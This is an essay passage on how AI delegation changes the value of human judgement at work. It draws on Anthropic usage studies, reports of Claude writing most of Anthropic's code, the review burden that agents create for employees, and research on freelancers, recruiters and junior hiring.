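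The balance between augmented use, where AI assists, and automated use, where people hand work over, has shifted back and forth on Claude.ai. Augmented conversations made up 57% of the total in January 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Automated ones then overtook them, by about 49% to 47%. In November 2025 augmented conversations led again, by 52% to 45% (Anthropic, 2026), and PPC Land puts their share at 53% in February 2026. Anthropic added features such as file creation and persistent memory during this period, so some of the movement may come from the product rather than from people's habits.

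Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate more work to it than Claude.ai users do. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of these businesses' traffic was automated, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. The automated share fell sharply in February 2026, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows were classified, so the fall is weak evidence of a change in how companies behave.

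This way of sorting conversations measures how people talk to the tool, which is only loosely related to how much they judge its work. Hatzidakis, the art teacher who rereads the chatbot's messages to parents and asks for another edit if the tone is wrong, would count as automating, because the conversation is a feedback loop. An adviser who discussed a letter with Claude for half an hour and then sent whatever came out would count as augmenting. The record also ends when the user copies the text, so it can't show whether the adviser then opened the mortgage contract.

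In the June edition Anthropic also rated, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself. The ratings were 0.37 points higher on average in Claude Code, its programming agent, than in chat and Claude Cowork. About two thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single request in Claude Code. The gap was smaller, but remained, when only sessions that ran on the same model were compared. The design of a tool may therefore affect how much judgement people use, although people who want to delegate may also choose the tool that makes it easy.

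Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring judgement. The researchers had a model list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Planning roughly corresponds to judgement and execution to implementation skill, so Claude was already making nearly a third of the planning decisions, where judgement matters most.

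Sessions also went better when the person seemed to know the subject. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for the groups rated intermediate or above. Verified success required evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Knowing how to program mattered less. People in software jobs succeeded in about 30% of sessions, and everyone else in about 26%. In one of Anthropic's examples, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert because they can specify exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong.

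These results support the economists who predict that judgement will earn more, though a working knowledge of the subject brought most of the benefit and deep mastery added little. The results are also partly circular, because models rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly for some other reason could make its user look like a novice.

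### Directing code instead of writing it

Anthropic's engineers delegate far more than most people. According to The State of AI, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its products in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In October 2026 the company disclosed in its filing for a stock market listing that Claude had written more than 90% of its code contributions in September and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that the company doesn't specify what counts as a contribution. The volume of code is a poor measure of useful work, because a good engineer may solve a problem by deleting code.

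Research requires more judgement than coding, since somebody has to decide which experiment is worth running. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the work of developing its new models in August 2026, up from about zero in February (ABC Color, *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos*, 2026). Claude took some part in more than 90% of research and development (iProfesional, *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic*, 2026), so in most of the work it contributed without leading. People still supervised the work that Claude led. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

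Engineers who direct this much work can't review it as the adviser reviews a letter. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, cites their estimate of how long employees would need to read what their agents write in a week. Marketing staff would need 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, finance staff 43, and engineers and researchers 424. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would finish less than a tenth of what their agents wrote.

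Much of that output is probably intermediate working that nobody needs to read, and tests can catch some of the errors in code. But the engineers still have to choose what to look at before they can judge whether it is good. Wilmers and colleagues call the resulting work "meta-work", which includes building tools to monitor agents, writing their specifications and having one agent review another. Employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). The agents do little to help them decide what matters. One engineer complained that an agent with a trivial request sounds as alarmed as one with a serious problem.

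When people hand work over to AI, they judge where errors are likely and how much each would matter. An engineer running dozens of agents has to estimate how often each one goes wrong.

### What other firms do

*Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, describes three problems that firms use generative AI to solve. Some firms use it to speed up the growing number of simple tasks that take up skilled workers' time. Others, where workers must consult several experts to finish a document, use it to predict what those experts would say. Still others use it to help beginners handle complex work sooner. The adviser's firm might do all three by having a tool draft routine letters, predict the tax specialist's advice, and help a trainee with trusts.

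How a person can check the output differs in each case. An adviser can compare a routine letter with the contract, but can check a prediction of a tax specialist's opinion only by asking the specialist, whom the firm was trying not to consult. A trainee may have nothing to compare the answer with.

In all these uses, the MIT researchers found professionals moving from doing the work to supervising it, which pilots and power-station operators have done for decades. Supervisory jobs vary widely in quality. Nuclear plant operators do demanding, well-paid work, while people who mind automated machines in factories often earn less, and employers find those jobs harder to fill. The researchers see the same range emerging with generative AI, from tedious checking of what the tool has written to interpreting and troubleshooting, which take more skill. They also found that employees had considerable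 discretion over how they used the tools, and that firms deployed them very differently. A job reviewing drafts may therefore require more or less judgement depending on how a manager organises it.

In *Why Companies That Choose AI Augmentation Over Automation May Win* (Harvard Business Review, 2026), Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, Jeff Hancock and Kate Niederhoffer argue that managers who use AI to augment their staff will do better in the long run. Cutting staff saves money immediately, while augmentation takes more investment before it pays off. But in their view, a company's long-term success depends on how employees feel about their work, whether they make real use of new tools and whether the best of them stay. An adviser who thinks the firm is recording their letters in order to replace them has little reason to improve the tool's drafts, and the best advisers can leave most easily.

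This reasoning is plausible as long as the firm needs its staff. If a tool can do the whole job, their resentment does the firm much less harm. It also matters how the firm reduces its workforce. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. A firm that shrinks by not replacing people who leave may never provoke the reaction that De Neve and colleagues expect, because the people who lose out never worked there. The interviewees also said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI, as advocates of redesigning workflows would predict. But Anthropic interviewed its own customers, so companies that tried AI and gave up are probably missing from the sample.

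Workers who delegate tasks to AI themselves seem to like it. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of their use, and those who automated more were more optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. They were also more likely to think that AI had made their skills more valuable, and just as likely to report learning more as those who automated less. But the respondents had chosen to use Claude and were often programmers or managers. Workers whose employers hand over their tasks for them may feel very differently. Anthropic also accepts that such self-assessments can't rule out skill erosion.

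### What checking involves and what it pays

Freelancers have no employer to train them or redesign their jobs, so they feel changes in demand early. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) draws on an unfinished interview study in which freelancers describe clients who generate a first draft with AI, notice that it reads that way, and hire someone to correct it for less than they once paid for original writing. The writer removes stock phrases and factual errors from a text whose argument someone else has settled. This takes implementation skill and an eye for errors, but the writer has no say in what the piece should be about.

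Translators went through this change before generative AI. As machine translation improved, agencies began hiring them to correct its output, a task called post-editing, and paid less for it than for translating from scratch. Rajpal argues that correcting a fluent but inaccurate sentence can take more care than writing a new one, so translators may do harder work for less money.

A lower rate per word needn't mean lower earnings, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that a translator working from scratch earns 10 cents a word and translates 500 words an hour, which makes $50. At 6 cents a word for post-editing, they must edit about 830 words an hour to earn the same. That is easy if the machine's draft is good, but if it isn't, they would have to skim. Paying by the word therefore rewards translators for checking less. Rajpal gives no figures for the discount or for hourly earnings, so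 the claim that freelancers are worse off rests mainly on freelancers' own accounts and on other research, which found that those in exposed occupations lost contracts and income.

In that research the most experienced and highly rated freelancers fared no better than the rest, and may have fared worse. If clients were paying more for judgement, these freelancers should have gained. Perhaps clients can't recognise judgement from a profile page, or perhaps the ratings mostly reflected good writing, which clients can now get for almost nothing. Rajpal expects AI agents to take over the correcting too, leaving freelancers who have spent years on it without their old craft or a new one.

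Recruiters who use generative AI keep the final hiring decision but lose control of the work that leads up to it. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters who had used these tools. Most insisted that they made the decisions, but the tools had often helped to define the job's requirements, write the interview questions and scoring guide, and summarise what candidates said. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" of the choice. If a summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, the recruiter can weigh everything in front of them fairly and still reject the wrong person.

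Many of the recruiters felt they had little choice about using AI, because managers demanded it or because applicants were sending so much AI-written material. They reported only marginal gains in efficiency. Surati and colleagues also found signs of deskilling, most severe among junior recruiters. Some recruiters who no longer trusted applications had begun to rely on a general impression of the person. These are the recollections of a small group, since only 3.4% of the 560 people contacted took part. But their accounts show how someone can keep payoff judgement in name while a tool chooses the facts on which that judgement is based.

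*Verification-Conditioned Use* interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. Whether they used AI depended less on the deadline or the difficulty of a task than on whether they could check the result. One used it only for things she already knew how to do, because otherwise she couldn't tell whether the answer was right. This is a sensible rule for a reviewer, but it gives beginners the least help with unfamiliar work, and if they break it they can't judge the output. Several felt more capable with AI but felt less ownership of the result. The researchers describe a "formative paradox", in which employers have started asking beginners for critical judgement just as shallower learning makes it harder to acquire.

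### Juniors and seniors in exposed jobs

If firms value judgement more and routine execution less, they should hire fewer beginners relative to experienced people. Fortune (2025) reported that a Stanford study of August 2025 found a 13% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Because the decline is relative to other workers, it can include jobs that firms never created as well as jobs they cut.

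Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, measured jobs' exposure to AI by what people already use Claude for, as well as by what AI could do in theory. By their measure, Claude covers 75% of computer programmers' work, according to TechInformed. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers since ChatGPT came out. But Hisokawa (2026), in *Anthropic Study Finds No AI Job Losses Yet*, reports that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in highly exposed occupations had fallen by roughly 14%. Hiring can fall without unemployment rising, because a graduate who stays at university or takes a job in a shop doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. Massenkoff and McCrory treat the evidence on hiring as tentative.

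The timing makes it hard to blame AI. US interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back, which tends to hurt newcomers first. Gan's figures on white-collar occupations also showed no change in trend after 2022. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that the company did not see a significant impact on the US labour market, where unemployment stood at 4.2%, according to Fortune (2026). However, the national unemployment rate could miss an effect on young people entering a few occupations, because they are a small part of the workforce.

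At Anthropic, an unusual company, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In an internal survey in April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study.

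Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that these are shares, and that Anthropic tripled in size. If technical staff also tripled, from 100 to 300, the number of juniors would have doubled, from 21 to 42, even as their share fell. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted in the Guardian also questioned the motives and framing of the study, which came out shortly before the company's expected listing. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits if people believe they can do a junior's work, although the finding that beginners lose out is not flattering to the company.

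Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement and put less weight on technical expertise and implementation. This is compatible with the Claude Code records, in which people who knew their subject did better, because the two findings concern different kinds of expertise. The managers meant specialised engineering knowledge, much of which Claude can supply, whereas the accountant's expertise was in knowing what the result had to do.

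Hochstein, a software engineer, doubts that Anthropic has a separate interview that tests for judgement, and worries about where senior engineers will come from if the industry stops hiring juniors. A firm that says it wants judgement may select for years of experience, which is easier to see on a CV. Its hiring figures would look the same whether it selected for judgement or for experience.

### Data that would show judgement gaining or losing value

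Wages alone would be misleading. Suppose a firm employs ten advisers at 100 a day each and, after adopting AI, keeps three at 150. Pay for an adviser with good judgement has risen by half, but the firm's total spending on advisers has fallen from 1,000 a day to 450. Researchers would need data on both pay and headcount for people doing comparable work.

They would also need to measure judgement directly. A freelance platform could plant errors in a sample of drafts, as Yin and colleagues propose, record how many each freelancer catches, and compare those scores with hourly earnings over several years. If the gap in earnings between the best and worst checkers widened, clients would be paying for judgement. If everyone's hourly rate moved towards the same low figure, clients would be treating checking as work anybody can do, as Rajpal fears. The platform would have to show clients the scores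 so that they could pay more for better checkers.

AI companies could repeat the count of planning decisions with each new model, on a fixed mix of tasks. If people's share of those decisions fell from 70%, they would be delegating more judgement. To learn whether the work had suffered, the companies would have to follow the results for months and see whether the code still worked or the client complained. If novices and experts began to get equally good results, a user's judgement would no longer make a difference to the quality of that kind of work.

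Senior pay rises both when firms want more judgement and when fewer people have it, but hiring data could help distinguish the two. If firms want more judgement, they should employ more experienced people at the higher pay. If they have instead stopped training beginners, the number of experienced people should eventually shrink as older ones retire. Comparing firms that adopted drafting tools early with similar firms that adopted them late would help rule out interest rates and other causes. Researchers would need each worker's age, pay, tasks and previous job, and payroll companies and national statistics offices hold more of that information than any AI company does.
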